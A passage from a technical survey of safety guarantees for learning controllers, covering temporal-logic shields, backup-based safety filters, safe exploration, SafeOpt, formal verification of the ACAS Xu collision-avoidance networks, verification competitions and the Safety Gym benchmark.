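Some safety rules concern the order of events. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", and compute a shield from them. In their main example, a learning program operates the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

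The method first translates the rules into an automaton, a finite set of states that records the relevant history, such as how recently the valve switched. It then combines the automaton with a coarse model of the tank that lists every possible change in water level. The result is a 602-state game between the system and its environment. In each round, the environment picks a water level the model allows, and the system then opens or closes the valve. The system loses if it breaks a rule.

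A program solves the game by finding the winning region, which contains the states from which the system can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. This is the finite-state version of the safe set. The shield forbids every action that could lead out of it. For the tank, this produces two thresholds that the rules do not state. The valve may not open when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would add 6 litres and take the level above the upper limit of 99. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which 3 litres may drain away.

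A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the learner's choice afterwards. In the second case, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions because the shield always replaces them, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation on a robot in a grid, a car circling a block, a submarine video game and the tank. The shielded learners broke no rules, and in most cases they also learned faster.

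The number of game states is the number of automaton states multiplied by the number of model states, but the model can leave out anything irrelevant to the rules. In the submarine game, the learner received full screen images, but the shield needed only the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers collected. Alshiekh and colleagues report computation times of two seconds or less. But two tanks governed by a joint rule could require about 362,000 game states, and three tanks 218 million.

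### Run-time assurance

Engineers can avoid computing the whole safe set if they have a simple controller they trust. In run-time assurance, a complex controller operates the system even though nobody has been able to verify it, and a monitor hands control to the trusted one when necessary. The complex controller may be a neural network or a human operator. Kerianne Hobbs, who co-wrote *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory on techniques that would allow authorities to certify learning controllers for aircraft and spacecraft.

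In the braking example, the monitor simulates the proposed action followed by full braking. If the simulated car stops before the queue, the real car may take the action. Otherwise, the monitor applies the brakes. The car always has a braking plan that works, because it only takes actions that leave it with one. Hsu and colleagues call this "model predictive shielding".

The monitor needs a model of the car, a braking rule and a small set of final states known to be safe, such as standing still. *Applied Safety Critical Control* shows that if a backup controller stabilises the system, simulating the system under that controller for a limited time gives all the information needed to enforce safety. Running one simulation per decision avoids the grid. Some engineers instead have the computer optimise a whole safe plan at each step. According to *A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework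 for Nonlinear Systems*, the computation this requires limits its use, and methods that compute safe sets scale poorly.

A weak backup controller makes the filter more cautious, not unsafe. If the backup braked at 2.5 metres per second squared, it would need 80 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so the monitor would intervene much earlier. A backup that could also steer round the queue would let the car get closer before the monitor intervened. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this type by the states in which each does not override the main controller.

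Since a bad backup only reduces performance, engineers can train one by reinforcement learning. Hsu and colleagues describe designs that treat the trained network as untrusted and check its plan by simulation before each action. If the network proposes a poor plan, the check fails and the system continues with the last plan that passed. An error in the model used for the check is more serious because it could let a dangerous plan pass.

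### Exploration that preserves a way back

A filter needs a model, but learners usually explore because they do not have a good one. Standard exploration algorithms seek out states they have rarely visited. Their guarantees assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most physical systems lack this property. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot take off again. The paper therefore allows only policies that keep a way back to a home state.

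Their learner starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs that could describe its surroundings. An operator may recall it at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, after the recall, some return policy would bring the learner home with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief. If δ is 0.98, a learning helicopter would have at least a 98 per cent chance of landing safely when the operator ended the experiment.

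The definition requires a single return policy that works across the possible worlds. This matters when, for example, a robot enters a valley with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and cannot tell which is which. A safe way home certainly exists, but whichever exit the robot picks, it has a 50 per cent chance of falling into the pit.

Averaging the possible worlds into a single model would also make some actions seem safer than they are. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get out eventually, when in reality it has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck forever.

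Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They subtract a penalty for each uncertain transition in the averaged model. If a transition has probability q of being possible, the penalty is 2q(1 − q), which is zero when q is 0 or 1 and largest when q is 1/2. They prove that the resulting figure never exceeds the true probability of return. The program can then find the best return policy by solving an ordinary MDP and the best exploration policy by solving a constrained one.

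They tested the method on a simulated rover crossing a real area of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1, with heights measured from orbit. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so a crater could trap it. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in one, after reducing its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units of entropy. Rovers that kept a way back learned more, reducing uncertainty by 7,680 units with the safety level δ at 0.98 and by 35,975 with δ at 0.70. A safety level of 1 was impossible. A version that used the averaged model without the penalty did as badly as the ordinary explorer. The safe method took about 5.9 seconds to plan each step with δ at 0.98, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary explorer.

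The ability to return is only one part of safety, because a robot could injure someone and still get back to where it started. Moldovan and Abbeel note that designers can add other limits, such as a maximum probability of leaving a set of states known to be safe.

### Exploration that enlarges a known safe region

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, extends a small region already known to be safe. A typical use is tuning a controller on a real robot, where each test of a setting gives a noisy score and a score below some threshold means damage. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapts the method to four-rotor drones.

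As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe it, the algorithm starts with at least one safe setting and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the score can change as the setting changes. After each test, a statistical model called a Gaussian process gives a lower and an upper confidence bound on the score of every setting. A new setting x′ counts as safe if, for some setting x that is already safe,

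ℓ(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ τ

Here ℓ(x) is the lower bound on the score at x, and τ is the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 10, the lower bound at setting 2.0 is 16, and the score can change by at most 20 per unit. Every setting within 0.3 of 2.0 is then safe, so the robot may try 2.3. If that test gives a lower bound of 14, the safe region extends to 2.5. The algorithm tests the most uncertain of the safe settings that might have the best score or enlarge the safe region. It finds the best setting it can reach this way, but it never discovers a better one that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe settings.

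Later versions cover more kinds of problems. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) handles several safety limits at once. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies the idea to a rover exploring an unknown map. The rover has to drive to a place to test it, so this version also requires a way back, as Moldovan and Abbeel's method does.

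SafeOpt's weak point is the width of its confidence bounds. The Gaussian process gives an estimate and a standard deviation σ for each setting, and SafeOpt uses the estimate plus or minus βσ as its bounds. The guarantee holds only if β is at least as large as the norm of the unknown function, which roughly measures how large and irregular the function is. Engineers normally cannot know this norm while they are still learning the function. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they know of used a rule of thumb instead, such as fixing β at 2, 3 or 4.

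They then tested β = 2 on artificial functions. For each of 100 functions they generated 10,000 data sets, and the true function went outside the bounds in an average of 2,727 of them, though the number varied widely between functions. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function, 2,862 runs tested at least one unsafe setting. These conditions were favourable, because the statistical model was exactly the right type for the functions. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on a bound on this norm.

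Fiedler and colleagues respond with a version whose safety depends on the Lipschitz constant instead of the norm. This is an improvement because an engineer can often say how fast a physical quantity can change. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) also relies on a safe starting point and a Lipschitz constant, but needs less computation.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep the norm but estimate it from data, with statistical guarantees, and have used the method on a real inverted pendulum. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that estimating the norm is difficult because finite data generally give only an underestimate, which makes the confidence bounds too narrow. That paper estimates the norm from how the approximation error shrinks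 as data accumulate. Any such estimate needs a further assumption, because data cannot rule out a sharp spike between two tested points.

### Why every guarantee needs prior knowledge

No algorithm can avoid this need, however much computing power it has. Suppose a robot has never pressed a certain button, which is harmless in one possible world and destroys the robot in another. The robot's observations so far are the same in both worlds, so without other information it has to behave the same way in both. It must either never press the button or risk destruction.

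Alshiekh and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. For any action the shield forbids, they construct a world that fits the model and everything observed so far. In that world, taking the action could lead to a broken rule whatever the agent does next. They accept as unavoidable that a shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

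The knowledge can take several forms, and in the examples above it is easy to see what happens if it is wrong:

| Method | What the designer must supply | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, barrier functions and backup controllers | A model of the motion and limits on disturbances | If the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car hits the queue at about 6 m/s despite braking fully from 45 m |
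| Shields | A finite model that includes every possible change | If water can flow in at 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102 |
| Exploration that preserves return | Probabilities for the possible worlds | If the map misses a steep ledge, the rover can drive down it and be unable to climb back |
| SafeOpt | A safe starting setting and a limit on how fast the score changes | If the score can change by 40 per unit, the setting 2.3 may score only 4 |

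The learner cannot simply collect this knowledge first. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating a Lipschitz constant from data requires tests, and those tests already have to be safe.

### When the model is wrong

Critics of this work can therefore object that the guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limitation into their game, in which the system counts as having won from the moment the environment does something the model does not allow. An overflow caused by inflow faster than the model allows would therefore not contradict their theorem.

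Hsu and colleagues reply that a guarantee states the conditions under which a system will not fail in specified ways, and does not promise absolute safety. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where the conditions include limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Making the conditions explicit lets other people check them and object to them. But somebody still has to show that real operation stays within them, and a theorem about the model cannot show that.

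One remedy is to add a robust margin by designing for the worst disturbance within stated limits. If the car's brakes might slow it by only 4 metres per second squared, the filter should require a gap of 50 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second, which rules out the original 45-metre gap. To allow for ice, on which the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second squared, the filter would have to require 100 metres, even on dry days. Assuming the worst about people is even more restrictive. Hsu and colleagues describe the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot assumes that anyone nearby may move in the most awkward way and so can hardly move. A wide margin helps with known kinds of error but cannot cover disturbances the designers didn't think to include.

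A system can instead learn how large the disturbances are. The car might record how hard it braked in its last ten stops and use the lowest figure as its limit. If that figure were 4.5, the car would need 44.4 metres to stop, and the 45-metre gap would be acceptable again. But even if conditions never change, the next stop has a 1 in 11 chance of being the weakest so far. Statistical methods can allow for this by adding a margin, as Tokmak and colleagues do for the norm, but they still depend on the future resembling the data. Hsu and colleagues find that filters which adjust their limits to people's observed behaviour usually no longer guarantee safety for all future time, unless the designers make further assumptions about people.

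Changing conditions make this harder, since a braking limit learned in summer may fail in winter. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys methods that keep adapting as the environment changes. These methods also need prior knowledge, such as a bound on how fast the environment can change. Without such a bound, a road that was dry at the last measurement could be icy at the next, and no learned braking limit would protect the car.

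Adaptive shields apply the same idea to the model behind a shield. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent, 2025) uses proofs that leave some quantities unspecified. For the car, such a proof could establish that it stops from speed v within v²/2b metres for any braking strength b. The shield would start with a cautious value of b and raise it as evidence accumulated, without a new proof. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield that depends on an MDP the system learns.

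Learning probabilities safely takes a lot of data. A learner with no other information needs 299 tries without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that an action's chance of failure is at most 1 per cent. It needs that many for every combination of state and action whose risk it cannot infer from others. The shield must also control the total risk of a run, since small risks add up over many actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses how to guarantee a stated level of probabilistic safety.

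An adaptive shield also has to keep the system safe during those 299 tries, when it has the least data. It can do so only if its initial model is cautious enough to include the real world among the possibilities. Learning then mostly lets the shield permit more actions, with a small chance that misleading data will make it too permissive. If the initial model excludes the real world, the shield may permit a fatal action before it has any data to correct the mistake.

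## Machine-checked proof: aircraft collision avoidance

The safety filters described above check each action a neural network proposes. Engineers can also try to prove in advance that the network behaves correctly. Much of the research on this approach has used one example, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which detects nearby aircraft and advises how to avoid them. The US Federal Aviation Administration led its development as a successor to TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft must carry. *ACAS X*, a web page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists versions for airliners (ACAS Xa), large unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu), small drones and helicopters.

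### From encounters to a table of advice

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that a collision avoidance system is hard to design because its sensors are noisy and because pilots and aircraft vary in how they respond. Engineers wrote the rules in TCAS by hand and refined them over decades. For ACAS X, they modeled encounters between aircraft as an MDP and had a computer work out the best advice.

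*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the version that advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal maneuvers. Its state has seven parts: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. Its five possible actions are to report that the aircraft is clear of conflict or to advise a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

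The designers set a large cost for a near collision and smaller costs for disruptive alerts. Dynamic programming then calculates a score for each action in each state, working backwards from the end of the encounter:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over b of Q(s′, b)

The score Q of action a in state s is the immediate reward plus the best score available in the next state s′, averaged over all possible next states.

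Suppose a near collision subtracts 10,000 points from the score and a turn advisory subtracts 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that the intruder will turn towards the aircraft in the next second. If it does, the best remaining option is a late turn, which loses 1 point and still leaves a 0.5 per cent chance of a near collision, for an average score of −51. If it does not, there is no more risk. Waiting therefore scores −5.1 on average. Turning now loses 1 point and leaves a 0.01 per cent chance of a near collision, for an average of −2, so the table entry is a turn advisory. If the chance of the intruder turning were only 1 per cent, waiting would score −0.51, which is better than any turn.

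The designers of ACAS X thus assign a penalty to harm instead of setting a limit on it, and accept a small risk of collision in exchange for fewer needless alerts. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) complemented the ACAS X team's own checks by applying formal probabilistic verification to the design, on tasks agreed with the team.

In flight, the exact state is always uncertain, so the system averages each action's scores over several possible states, weighted by how likely each state is, and chooses the action with the highest average. If there are several intruders, it combines the scores it calculates for each one.

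### Compressing the table into neural networks

The table for ACAS Xu covers 120 million states. With five scores for each state, it contains 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers made it 180 times smaller by removing states where the scores change smoothly. Any modern computer could store this, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues wanted a version that would run on existing equipment, and they judged that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

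They trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, but its preferred advice differed from the table's in 2.02 per cent of states, about 2.4 million. The best alternative they considered, a decision tree, differed in over 6 per cent even at 100 megabytes.

The best and second-best actions often have similar scores, so a small error can change the advice. A network trained to minimise ordinary squared error reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. When Julian and colleagues increased the penalty for errors that could change which action came first, the figure rose to between 90 and 94 per cent.

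The network was also 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. In 10 million simulated encounters, the rate of near collisions was 1.472 per 10,000 with the table and 1.846 with the first set of small networks. Changes to the training data and method lowered the networks' rate to 1.451. If all the encounters counted equally, there were about 1,451 near collisions with the final networks and 1,472 with the table, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

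A computer can check every entry in a table, but a neural network also gives advice for the infinitely many inputs between the table's states. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour for all of these inputs, and they describe the use of neural networks in certified, safety-critical avionics as unprecedented.

### How Reluplex checks a network

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues developed a program to answer this kind of question and tested it on a prototype set of the 45 networks. Each network has 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

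Once each ReLU is fixed as on (passing a positive value) or off, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Reluplex checks each property by searching for an input that violates it. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. The search delays for as long as possible the choice of whether each ReLU is on or off, and it temporarily allows a ReLU's output to differ from the value its input implies.

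Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, x, and two ReLUs. The first ReLU receives x, the second receives −x, and the network's output is the sum of their outputs. The question is whether an x between 0 and 1 can make the network's output at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises the network's output to 0.5. To make the sum correct, it sets the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still zero, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and outputs zero. All the conditions hold, so the answer is yes, and Reluplex never had to consider the on and off cases separately.

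If the input could only be between 0 and 0.4, the first ReLU could pass on at most 0.4 and the second would always pass on zero. Reluplex would therefore have proved that the output cannot reach 0.5. Calculating these ranges often shows that a ReLU is always on or always off.

After repairing the same ReLU five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the calculated ranges often determined whether each of the others was on or off. They also tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. The best of them solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

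### Results for the prototype networks

Katz and colleagues then checked ten more demanding properties, some of them on many networks. Six of them give a good picture of the results:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
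| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 7.8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network checked | 5.4 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network checked | Timed out |
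| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network advises either that or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network checked | 11.1 hours |

The two properties that failed did so for different reasons. The last one in the table exposed a real fault, an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. In the other case, the developers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to advise a turn when the intruder is already far away. This behaviour may well be reasonable, but then the property did not describe well what the developers wanted, and proving it would have had little value.

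Katz and colleagues also asked whether small changes in the inputs could alter a network's advice. In one of the five situations they tested, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a way to alter the advice by changing each input by at most 0.05. It also proved that changes of at most 0.025 could not alter the advice in that situation.

### From correct advice to safe flight

A proof that a network has a certain property does not show that an aircraft using the network will avoid collisions. One proved property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching from directly ahead. A network that advised strong left and strong right turns in alternate seconds would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would continue almost straight towards the intruder. To rule this out, engineers need a closed-loop analysis, which follows the network and the moving aircraft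 together over many decisions. ACAS Xu starts giving advice when the intruder is 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) away, so even if both aircraft fly towards each other at the highest speed it covers, 1,200 feet per second, it makes about 25 decisions before they meet.

Bak and Tran (2022) carried out such an analysis in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They first modified the system to round positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. This limits the number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on every one, however complicated the networks are.

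Their program starts from states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude. It calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and runs the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the advice that led to the collision. It repeats this second by second. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision. If every path ends before that, the rounded system is safe.

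Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows all advice exactly and at once. They still could not prove the rounded system safe, and as they made the rounding finer, they found collisions in the original system too. They could prove the rounded system safe only with stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed. Bak and Tran studied the same 45-network design as the earlier proofs, so their result shows how little those proofs established about collisions.

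Another approach starts from the motion of the aircraft. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues studied the table form of ACAS X using a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with separate decisions, such as an instruction to climb. They determined the positions in which the advice is safe under precise assumptions, and formally verified the result. Katz and colleagues suggested combining this work with theirs. If the aircraft's motion is safe whenever the advice meets certain conditions, and the networks' advice always meets them, then the aircraft avoid collisions under the stated assumptions.

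Those assumptions can make a large difference. Suppose two aircraft at the same height will collide in 20 seconds unless one of them climbs. A pilot who responds to the instruction after 5 seconds and climbs at 25 feet per second gains 375 feet in that time, but one who responds after 15 seconds gains only 125 feet. A theorem that assumes a response within 5 seconds does not cover the slower pilot. Similar assumptions can affect the system's design. Earlier work optimised the advice for pilots who respond to every alert in the same predictable way, and Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that real deviations from this can make the system less safe.

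In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) object that existing analyses severely restricted how the intruder could fly. They treat the encounter as a game between the two aircraft and prove conditions under which some manoeuvre will always prevent a collision. This result is stronger because it allows the intruder more freedom, but ACAS X would still have to choose that manoeuvre.

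Even a closed-loop proof would not show that a finished product is safe. In the design that Julian and colleagues describe, the software adjusts the network's scores before choosing the advice, for example so that a strong turn does not end too early. A property of the original scores may not hold after this adjustment. The product must also handle several intruders and faulty sensor readings, which is one reason engineers also use stress tests and service records.

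When Katz and colleagues wrote their paper, developers had mainly built ACAS Xu around the lookup table, and the prototype networks were only a possible replacement. Faults in those networks therefore do not show that ACAS X is unsafe in service.

### Rounding errors and contradictory answers

Proofs about networks usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the standard double-precision format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting 10¹⁶ from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore produce slightly different scores because they add numbers in a different order. If two actions have almost equal scores, that difference can change the advice.

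Reluplex itself uses rounded arithmetic, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 of its main calculation steps, it measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee they are correct. The objection is strongest for properties that only just hold, since errors this small should not matter when the margin is wide.

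The problem persists in newer programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between verification tools. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a rule of the problem by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 they required a counterexample's input to satisfy the rules exactly, but still gave full points if the network's output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001.

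Tools could still contradict each other. On a set of 50 adaptive cruise control properties, the tool α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property had both a proof and a counterexample that earned full points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the classification of such borderline cases can depend on numerical details of how a computer runs the network.

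Verification tools can also contain programming errors. In the main track of the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, and they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On 200 properties of image-recognition networks, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT received full points because no other tool found a counterexample, although seven of its answers on another benchmark counted as incorrect.

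It would be better if each tool produced a proof that a simpler, separate program could check. Katz and colleagues listed this as future work in 2017. Ladner and colleagues still describe it as a longer-term goal for the competition, so accepting most results currently means trusting the tool that produced them.

### How far verification has scaled

Verification has become much faster since Reluplex. The 2026 competition included all ten original ACAS Xu properties, which required 186 checks across the 45 networks. Three tools completed every check within the limit of 116 seconds each, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, and produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Hardware accounts for some of the improvement, since the three tools ran on graphics processors.

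The best tools also work differently, calculating a range for each value in the network, layer by layer, and splitting the problem when the ranges are too wide to be useful. In the two-ReLU network above, if x lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU can pass on anything from 0 to 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper limit of 2. The output can't exceed 1, though, because the two ReLUs are never on together. If the tool considers negative and positive values of x separately, it gets the correct limit for each.

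*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in its main track, or about 94 per cent. This result is weak evidence about networks in general, because participants propose the problems, vote on which to include in the main track and can tune their tools to them.

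The largest network on which α,β-CROWN solved every problem was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But difficulty does not depend on size alone. Image problems usually cover small changes to one picture, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of positions and speeds. Some much smaller image networks also remain difficult. The best tool solved 89 per cent of the problems on a network with 3.6 million parameters. On a set of traffic-sign networks with at most 1.7 million parameters, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 problems, and no tool proved any property.

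Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but it has a drawback. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained in this way. α,β-CROWN ran 60,000 checks on them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, and timed out on about 5 per cent overall and over 14 per cent for one of the networks. The best of the six classified 85 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60 per cent of the images that small changes would not affect the answer.

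The results for control are more encouraging. The competition included 12 small networks meant to certify that a control system stays within safe states, like the safety values and barrier functions described earlier. Each problem covered the whole bounded state space, not just the surroundings of one example. Three tools solved all 12, proving six correct and finding counterexamples to the other six. An engineer can therefore sometimes use a neural network to approximate a safe set and then prove the approximation valid. So far this has worked for systems with two to six state variables, whereas a drone has twelve.

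AI systems are also beginning to write the verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. None of Vibecheck's answers in the main track counted as incorrect, which is impressive for a new tool, but users may reasonably want independently checkable proofs from software that an AI system largely wrote.

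### Standards and certification

Approving ACAS X is separate from approving neural networks in aircraft. RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, published performance standards for ACAS Xa in 2018 (DO-385) and ACAS Xu in 2020 (DO-386). These standards set out what the equipment must do. Approving a learned component raises further questions, such as whether its training data were adequate and whether it behaves correctly on untested inputs.

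Regulators have begun to address these questions. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a technical report on using formal methods to gain assurance about learned components. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them, but leaves more autonomous systems for later.

Some components are also easier to check than a collision avoidance system. The 2026 competition included networks for condition-based maintenance, which help engineers decide when a part needs attention. Seven tools solved all 62 problems about these networks. Such a network is a more realistic early candidate for certification because a mechanic can inspect the part before acting on the network's estimate, while an aircraft given the wrong turn advice may have only seconds to correct it.

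## Simulation: benchmark experiments and searches for failures

Researchers use simulation to compare learning algorithms on standard tasks, and test engineers use it to search for situations where a finished system fails.

### Safety Gym

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei complained that researchers tested safe learning algorithms on different tasks, which made their results hard to compare. In 2019 their employer, OpenAI, released Safety Gym, a set of 27 simulated tasks, 18 with hazards and nine without.

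The set has three robots. Point can only turn and move across a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. A robot has to reach a series of places, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. On the way it must avoid some of the following: circles on the floor that count as dangerous, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The program rearranges everything at the start of each run, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

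A run lasts 1,000 steps, and each step on which the robot does something unsafe adds 1 to the run's cost. Ray and colleagues set the limit on expected cost at 25 per run, so a robot could behave unsafely on an average of 2.5 per cent of steps and still count as safe.

They tested two standard learning algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, and a Lagrangian version of each, which penalises cost using a multiplier adjusted during training. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam had helped develop two years earlier and which recalculates its penalty at every update. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO scores 1 in each column.

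| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian versions removed about 97 per cent of the excess cost but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. CPO earned much more reward but exceeded the cost limit on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues found this surprising because the original CPO experiments had favoured CPO. They attribute the result to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones.

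Their comparison differed somewhat from the earlier one. They left out the learned prediction of failure that the original experiments added to the cost, tuned each algorithm by hand, and trained each one only three times per task. But CPO's excess cost was more than 20 times that of either Lagrangian method, a difference too large to dismiss easily.

None of the constrained algorithms learned to walk safely on the Doggo tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's average reward rounded to 0.00. CPO earned about half as much reward as PPO and had a slightly higher excess cost, even though PPO is not trained to limit cost.

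### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly use a successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed at Peking University. It keeps the navigation tasks and adds tasks in which a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. The cost limit of 25 is also still in use. For example, *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) applies it to new versions of the Goal tasks.

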